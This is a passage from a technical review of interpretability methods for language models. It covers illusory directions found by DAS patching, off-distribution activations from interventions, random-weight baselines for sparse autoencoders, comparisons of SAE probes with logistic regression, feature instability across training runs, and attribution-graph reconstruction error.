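| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Along v | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| All three units | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

The output is what it would be if v carried x, yet h₃ is still 1. Other tests also support v. A probe along v reads x perfectly, because the projection onto v is always x/√2. The gradient, which Guo and colleagues used to correct misleading probe coefficients, correctly predicts that adding (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, but that edit never occurs when the network runs normally.

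The two parts don't have to be equal, although Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture has the largest effect. If the direction makes an angle α with the h₁ axis, the patch produces a fraction sin 2α of the full change, so patching along a direction only 15 degrees from the disconnected unit still produces half of that change.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between used and unused directions is artificial in this network. In rotated coordinates, v becomes a unit that holds x/√2 and feeds the output with weight √2, while the other two units are disconnected and dormant. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates. A researcher therefore needs a reason to treat some units as more meaningful than others before calling a direction illusory in a real model. Makelov and colleagues rely on the boundaries between components, since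 attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

### Name positions and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues first looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues gave to Pythia models. For example, if a sentence first mentions a shopping trip by Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out the circuit for this task. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads, chiefly three in layers 9 and 10, use it to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

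Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position among that MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. They measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' output scores, then calculated the percentage of this preference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average, and a negative value means the patch strengthened it.

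Their main diagnostic is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and repeat the patch. This part is easy to find in the MLP, where a matrix reduces 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so there they removed the part that does not affect where the three name-picking heads attend.

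| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP does not reproduce the effect at all. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching this direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, though by a far smaller margin. Comparing effect sizes is also not enough to show that the model uses a direction, because in the three-unit network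 patching along v has exactly the same effect as patching everything.

Two further results count against the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues found that the effect also occurred in larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% once they separated its disconnected and connected parts. They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output. This removed more of the preference than the original direction did, which suggests that the effect depends on the MLP's position in the model rather than what it has learned.

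A second experiment tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, with a separate direction trained for each of 40 pairs of facts. Patching along such a direction can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches strongly changed the answers, but this effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction, which the model does not use, was removed. Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect on the answers.

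This also helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix, can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resemble interventions along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

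Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. Their results could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. They consider this less likely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between such components. The result with random weights supports their view, since a random MLP cannot have learned a pair of opposing signals.

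### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that these directions exist but see them as facts about how networks represent information, not as illusions.

Their central objection is that the definition also counts desirable explanations as illusions. They apply the diagnostic to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a second part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which changes it. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains and h₃ counts as an illusion under the diagnostic.

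That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching along it, which gives an output of 5 and preserves h₃'s whole effect. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling makes the problem worse, but working through the patch shows the opposite. However, v also keeps its whole effect after rescaling, because the network's single output is connected to only one direction, and every direction with any effect reduces to that one. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate h₃ from v here, even with rescaling.

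The connected part of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, so a direction in this MLP can fail the test. Still, Wu and colleagues' more general point holds for real models. Activations vary with the inputs, and some of this variation can lie along directions that later components ignore. A large disconnected part is therefore a reason to suspect an error, but not proof of one. The results from patching the whole MLP and from the random weights are stronger evidence against the MLP direction.

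Wu and colleagues also argue that the cases in real models result from the training and evaluation set-up. In the name task, the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They show that the other measure, the share of the score difference removed, can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half the preference. But GPT-2's preferences are much stronger. Its typical odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7% of the score difference would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1. That is a real effect for one component at one token position, but a researcher who judged DAS by changed answers would not have been misled by it.

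Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual-recall experiment is more damaging. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so the test supports only the hypothesis that the patch makes the model return the other prompt's answer. They suspect that many directions would pass such a test but few would work for other facts. This weakens the experiment as evidence that DAS misleads people who use it properly, but it does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new. Wu and colleagues also object to inferring causes from how activations are distributed, but Makelov and colleagues didn't rely on that alone. They removed the disconnected part and repeated the patch.

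The two groups largely agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name task, patching along their direction changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also traced most of the signal to that layer's attention heads, as Wang and colleagues had. Both groups think such directions are common in MLPs and that DAS can find good ones elsewhere. They disagree partly about what a successful patch is supposed to show. It shows that someone can control the output along v, but not that the model normally uses v to produce it.

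### Activations outside the natural range

In the three-unit network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x). Patching all three units keeps that form, but patching along v gives (2, 1, 1), which no input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues found that such departures from natural activations are common. They measured them in DAS, in patches that add the average difference between two classes, and in SAE reconstructions. They also note that some experiments multiply the strength of dictionary features by as much as 15.

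Swapping coordinates between natural activations almost inevitably produces some activations outside the natural set. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

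An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the change. The paper calls it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Its example is a network with two inputs of class A and two of class B. One hidden unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The sum is 0, 0, −1 and −2 on the four natural inputs, so the unit always outputs zero. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both B inputs as A, as intended, but the answers alone do not reveal that they come from different units. For one input, the change comes through a unit that class A also uses. For the other, the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the normally silent unit outputs 0.5 while no other unit is active.

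Such a departure undermines the claim that the model normally computes class A in this way, but not the claim that adding the vector produces the answer A. Even the second claim may hold only in the contexts tested, because Grant and colleagues also show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

### Held-out tests, distance checks and constraints

In an ordinary model, researchers have no ground truth about which patches worked through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the experiment and become active only when an intervention pushes later activations beyond the values those prompts produce. Switching the pathways off shows whether a successful patch depended on them. The tasks were choosing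 "is" or "are" to match a noun, and choosing "he" or "she".

Held-out tests did not expose the problem. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with three of the four kinds of planted pathway, DAS changed the answer as intended in 87–91% of tests on unseen prompt pairs. In 90–95% of those successes, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is strong, that happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful and designed many of them to favour the expected answer. The experiment therefore shows that DAS will use such a pathway if one exists, but it does not measure how often they exist in ordinary models.

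On the pronoun task, measuring how far patched activations lie from natural ones also failed to pick out the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In those successes, the patched activations tended to lie closer to natural ones than they did in genuine successes. The same happens in the three-unit network, where the patch along v ends 1.22 from the nearest natural activation and the patch to h₃ ends 1.41 away.

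This is a problem for tools that use distance as a warning. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing models that score AI responses, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each direction normally varies, exceeds 2. It classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. This rule would misclassify many genuine patches, because a patch that works has a large effect by definition. Taken literally, the threshold would also flag nearly all natural activations, because a typical vector from a 768-dimensional normal distribution has a distance of about 28. Liu and Chen found Mahalanobis distance inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82.

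Liu and Chen got better results by examining the layers after the patch. They limited each later MLP unit to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single units outside their range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compared combinations of units did better in most of those cases but stayed at chance for pronouns in Qwen.

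Constraining the search can also help. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for producing unnatural activations in later layers. On the pronoun task, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty works only if the search can reach the directions that carry the real signal. When they barred DAS from those directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes came from planted pathways. Grant and colleagues instead pulled patched activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy, although they caution that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

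In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful patches by standard methods depended heavily on units outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen, where about 30% of DAS's successes on the verb task and 12–14% on the pronoun task had this dependence when they barred DAS from the clearest directions. Without planted pathways, they could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong in these cases. The same check caught 80–94% of the cases that relied on planted pathways with out-of-range units, but at most 2.6% of those with unnatural combinations. The low figure for ordinary models is therefore evidence only against pathways that push single units out of range.

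### When the causal test inherits the error

To combine the two approaches, a researcher might find a concept direction with a probe and then patch along it to check that the model uses it. In the three-unit network, v passes both tests, but the probe succeeds because of h₁ and the patch succeeds because of h₂. The patch cannot reveal the mistake because the size of its change depends on the same projection that the probe reads. The two positive results then look like independent evidence that the model uses v, even though neither result establishes this.

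*Parasite Features* (2026) extends this argument to any two causally unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output, even if they are not at right angles. For instance, one might concern grammatical number and the other gender. The error can also remain when the search has only one solution, so making DAS find a unique answer would not remove it.

Patching is a fairer test when the researcher chooses the direction without reference to the output. Suppose she fits a probe to x alone, using the smallest weights that recover x. The weights are (½, 0, ½), because h₂ never varies and so carries no information about x. Patching along that direction from x = 3 into x = 1 gives (3, 0, 3), a natural activation, although this still leaves open whether the network uses h₁ or h₃. DAS, by contrast, optimises the effect on the output, and v does as well as h₃ by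 that standard. If she tries thousands of dictionary features and keeps those with the largest effects, she is again selecting by output and loses much of the probe's advantage.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching results on similar grounds. Its method chooses subspaces of the residual stream that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than those with the largest effects, which should make unnatural combinations less likely. The argument is reasonable, but the planted pathways show why it needs a direct test.

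Evidence about which components write and read a direction is less likely to share the error. Makelov and colleagues found that only the heads Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different amounts along the residual-stream direction for the two name orders. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-picking heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The MLP direction did not fit the circuit this way. Patching it adds a strong name-position signal to the residual stream, but the MLP adds very little of this signal on ordinary sentences.

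## Comparisons of learned features with random and simple alternatives

Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS could find an effective direction even in an MLP with random weights, where there was no learned structure to find. Learned features need the same kind of null comparison. A researcher who builds a circuit from dictionary features without comparing them with random ones can't tell how much of the result comes from the model.

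*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance. At a 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise give about fifty positives.

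The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomized. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with some accuracy. A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. Effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with.

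Such effects can arise because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews, and the researcher may credit the network with a concept of sentiment that it never learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test that compares the trained network with a randomised one. For probing, this test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block of layers tests only that block's contribution.

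### Dictionaries with random parts

An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting what one of these parts can learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting values stays at 0.8 or more.
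- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which texts activate a feature stay random, while the thresholds and directions are free to change.

They trained these dictionaries and ordinary SAEs, each with 73,728 features, on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They then ran four common tests. One, variance explained, measures how closely the dictionary reproduces activations. The probing test trains a probe on only the one or five features whose strength differs most between texts with and without a concept. The editing test copies feature strengths from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. The results below are averages over three training runs of one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 features active per token.

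| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

In the fourth test, a language model wrote a description of each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one.

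Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on all four tests, because the closest baseline differs by test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing and descriptions. In their own significance tests, across three layers in two models, the trained SAE does significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per condition, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines perform equally well.

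The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even a little learning made a clear difference. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, while a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of starting values scored 0.56.

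The frozen encoder is a better comparison than the frozen decoder for descriptions and probing, because these depend on feature strengths, which the encoder still learns when only the decoder is frozen. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions that predicted more than 70% of texts correctly, so training greatly improves how well people can describe features. On single-feature probing, where guessing gives 50%, the frozen encoder still achieved more than half of the trained SAE's margin over chance, because a few of its tens of thousands of features will track any concept fairly well.

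A weakness of the editing test is that an edit with no effect should score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. A random dictionary scores nearly as well there mostly because neither edits facts effectively.

The results therefore support a narrower claim, which Korznikov and colleagues also make, that passing these tests is not sufficient evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

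### Tests with known features

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations instead of the language model's. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then compared the learned directions with the true ones.

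When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch, recovered three. BatchTopK and the two other designs that failed still explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

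So a dictionary can reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of what produced them, and it is most likely to miss the rare concepts. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently, unlike real concepts. TopK's large advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one.

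### Probes with and without learned features

Random dictionaries test whether training adds anything, but practical users also need to know whether features beat simpler tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, including spotting front-page headlines, recognising logical entailment and telling human text from machine text. To build each SAE probe, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

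In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who tries every available method on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final result. This directly tests a combination against its best part.

With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. Features were expected to help more in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful variables might prevent overfitting. The study therefore varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. With up to half of the training labels flipped, validation data was no longer reliable for choosing between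 probes, so the study compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

The SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", the best single feature scored a nearly perfect 0.99 on English text (guessing scores 0.5), but 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so the apparent feature for a kind of room was partly a feature for English words.

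The measured advantage of SAE probes depends heavily on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, instead of its strength at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this change raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they improved the ordinary probes in a comparable way, by letting them learn which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7%.

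Korznikov and colleagues cite two other works that reached similar conclusions about SAEs. One is AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The other is a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who announced in its title that they had negative results on practical tasks and were giving SAE research lower priority.

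### Finding concepts nobody labelled

All of these probing tasks start with a labelled concept. A dictionary might do worse than the alternatives on every known concept and still be useful if it reveals unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence on this from two datasets with hidden faults.

One dataset labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. According to a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the feature was correct far more often than logistic regression. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full test set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The vote may also have overcounted the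 errors, since an earlier check with human speakers found 13% disagreement.

The other dataset contains text written by humans and by machines. The feature that best separated the two responded mainly to full stops, and the researchers then noticed that the machine texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Any probe for machine writing trained on this data could have learned to detect punctuation instead.

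In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could reveal the same fault. For example, they ran the second classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The information was therefore available without an SAE, but they already knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have looked otherwise. They also point out that labels for many SAE features already exist online, and that features can separate several patterns which an ordinary probe merges into one score.

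Two cases without a control group are weak support for discovery, and the labels that make discovery convenient can be wrong. One feature identified Italian places almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, yet its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who saw that label in an attribution graph would probably conclude that the model was representing academics. The more favourable studies that Kantamneni and colleagues cite each examine a single example in depth and vary in how carefully they treat baselines. In one of these studies, Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to remove a bias from a classifier.

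### Features that change between training runs

If features belong to the model, retraining the SAE should find them again. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only 30% of features recurred when they retrained an SAE on Llama-3-8B from a different random start.

More training data helps, but standard scores don't show how much is needed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

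| Design (Gemma-2-2B) | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on fewer tokens were already close to the 500-million-token SAE on reconstruction and single-feature probing. A dictionary can therefore appear fully trained on these measures while most of its features are still changing. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its match from the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

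These figures may be too high. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both features have the same index in their respective dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values, in which case some of the agreement comes from the shared start. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, although most of its directions had barely moved. However, none of these studies compared two full-size runs, so the highest achievable share is unknown.

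Instability matters less if the unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that fail to recur across runs tend to lie in subspaces that do recur, and that these features carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction (cited in Delisle and Tan; Ghosh and colleagues). Instability would then not undermine a claim about a group of features, but it would still undermine a circuit diagram with one label per feature, because a second run could produce a diagram with different nodes.

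### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the features that mattered most to the model were less stable than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features, on average, had no match in another run, whereas 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have lacked one.

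They trace this to massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP layers produce these values, and attention heads in many models attend by default to the tokens that have them. Because these values are so much larger than the rest, a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

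This dominant direction distorts reconstruction scores. SAEs reproduce it almost perfectly, so if it accounts for a share w of the variance:

error on everything else ≈ reported error ÷ (1 − w)

If one dominant direction accounts for 99% of the total variance, a reported error of 0.2% amounts to 20% of the remaining variance when all of the error lies outside that direction. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

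The effect on feature rankings also depends on how an SAE divides the dominant direction among its features. If p is the dominant direction and q is an unrelated one, an SAE could write 6p with one feature along p at strength 6, or with two features, 0.6p + 0.8q and 0.6p − 0.8q, each at strength 5, because their q parts cancel. The training objective of a TopK SAE limits how many features are active but does not penalise large strengths, so it does not favour the single feature, and each run learns a different set of partly aligned ones.

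Setting the second feature to zero changes the reconstruction to 3p + 4q, which has lost half of p and gained a large amount of q that was never in the activation. This makes the model's predictions worse, so the feature looks important. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction. That alone caused 88–100% of the damage, which suggests that most of the damage came from disrupting the cancellation between features.

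Here, combining the two methods clearly compounds an error. The dictionary contains an arbitrary set of features, and ablation ranks them highest, even though this causal test should expose them as arbitrary. Researchers use such rankings to select features for circuits.

The proposed repair is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 33.9%. For an existing SAE, leaving partly aligned features out of the ranking gave similar stability and excluded fewer than 4% of features. Penalising large strengths also works. The example suggests it should, because the pair of features needs a total strength of 10 and the single feature needs 6. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the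 recurring share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Delisle and Tan also checked whether the repaired rankings were more useful. They patched the strengths of five top features to try to switch the model between "is" and "are", as a change of subject should. A patch counted as a success only if a control edit to some other noun left the verb unchanged. The success rate rose from 0% to 7.1% in GPT-2, 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 2.0% in Qwen. Feature descriptions became more accurate in most of the affected models. However, probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, and only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred after the repair.

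Better training can therefore remove a serious fault, but this fault does not explain the poor probing results. Most of the comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2, and neither Gemma-2 model had the reversed ranking. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

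### Rare features and rewording

A feature that is active on a text should also stay active on a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on GPT-2 and allowed 32, 64 or 128 features to be active on each input.

For rare features (those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs), the average chance of staying active in a paraphrase fell from 64.5% with 32 places to 49.7% with 128. The size of the dictionary made almost no difference. The extra places go to weak features just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push these below it. Of the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Reconstruction improved as the number of places grew, so tuning the SAE for reconstruction would have made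 its rare features less reliable.

Some of this may be legitimate, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when the word changes. But some is a training fault that can be reduced. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that pushes the features active on the original text to rank above their close competitors on the paraphrase. It raised the figure for rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

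### New combinations of concepts

The comparisons so far concern how well features do on their own. Whether features and probes fail together matters more to someone using one to check the other. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation where both fail, in which concepts the model has represented before appear in a combination that the training data lacked.

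The difficulty comes from fitting many concepts into few dimensions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three concepts share a two-dimensional space, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each input contains two of them, and the activation is the sum of their directions. The training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe for concept 1 that best separates the two training cases has the score 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5:

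| Concepts present | Activation | Probe score | Is concept 1 present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (−1, 0) | −2.5 | No |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0, −1) | −1.5 | Yes |

The probe classifies the training examples perfectly but gets the new combination wrong. An SAE can make the same mistake. It can reproduce both training activations exactly with one feature along (1, 1) and another along (−1, 0). This is sparser than the true description, which needs two features for each activation. The first feature looks like it represents concept 1, because in training it is active exactly when concept 1 is present. On (0, −1) neither feature is active, so the SAE, like the probe, indicates that concept 1 is absent.

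Someone who knew the three true directions could get the right answer, because concepts 1 and 3 are the only pair that adds up to (0, −1) with positive strengths. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same in larger simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. An algorithm that was given the true directions and solved for the strengths separately on each input classified about 97% of new combinations correctly at every size. SAE features had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. With up to 500 concepts, an older technique that alternates between solving for strengths and adjusting directions reached 92%, compared with 83% for the probe, but it fell behind with many more concepts.

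The problem was mainly the SAE's directions. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the slower algorithm, recovery of the true concepts hardly improved. This suggests that better training could help, though nobody yet knows how to learn good directions at the scale of a real language model. On Gemma-2-2B, the older technique averaged 95.8% across eight ordinary classification tasks, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on raw activations. None of these tasks withheld a combination of concepts, so they don't test the main claim on real text.

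The simulations are also indirect evidence about shared errors, because they measure how often each method fails on new combinations, and two methods with similar failure rates could still fail on different inputs. But both methods learn from the same incomplete set of combinations, so there is reason to expect their errors to overlap. In such cases, it is more informative to collect examples in which a concept appears without the concepts that usually accompany it.

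Mechanism analysis may reveal a gap in the dictionary here that the probe does not. In the three-concept example, the SAE reproduces none of the activation (0, −1), so an attribution graph would assign all of it to an error node. Such a gap is much harder to recognize in a real model, because some error is always present. The standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained on ordinary text.

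## How much of the model a circuit of learned features reproduces

An attribution graph assigns whatever its dictionary misses to error nodes, so researchers can measure part of what the graph leaves unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the graph construction method that later work builds on. They made graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Every step of the method leaves something out, and some of these losses are much easier to measure than others.

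### Replacing the MLP layers

The first step replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders. Because the features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers, its substitute for the MLP output at layer l is a sum:

ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

Here a(k) lists the feature strengths at layer k, and W(k→l) holds the directions that those features write to layer l. The loss at this step is the reconstruction error, which measures how far ŷ(l) is from the real output. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7%.

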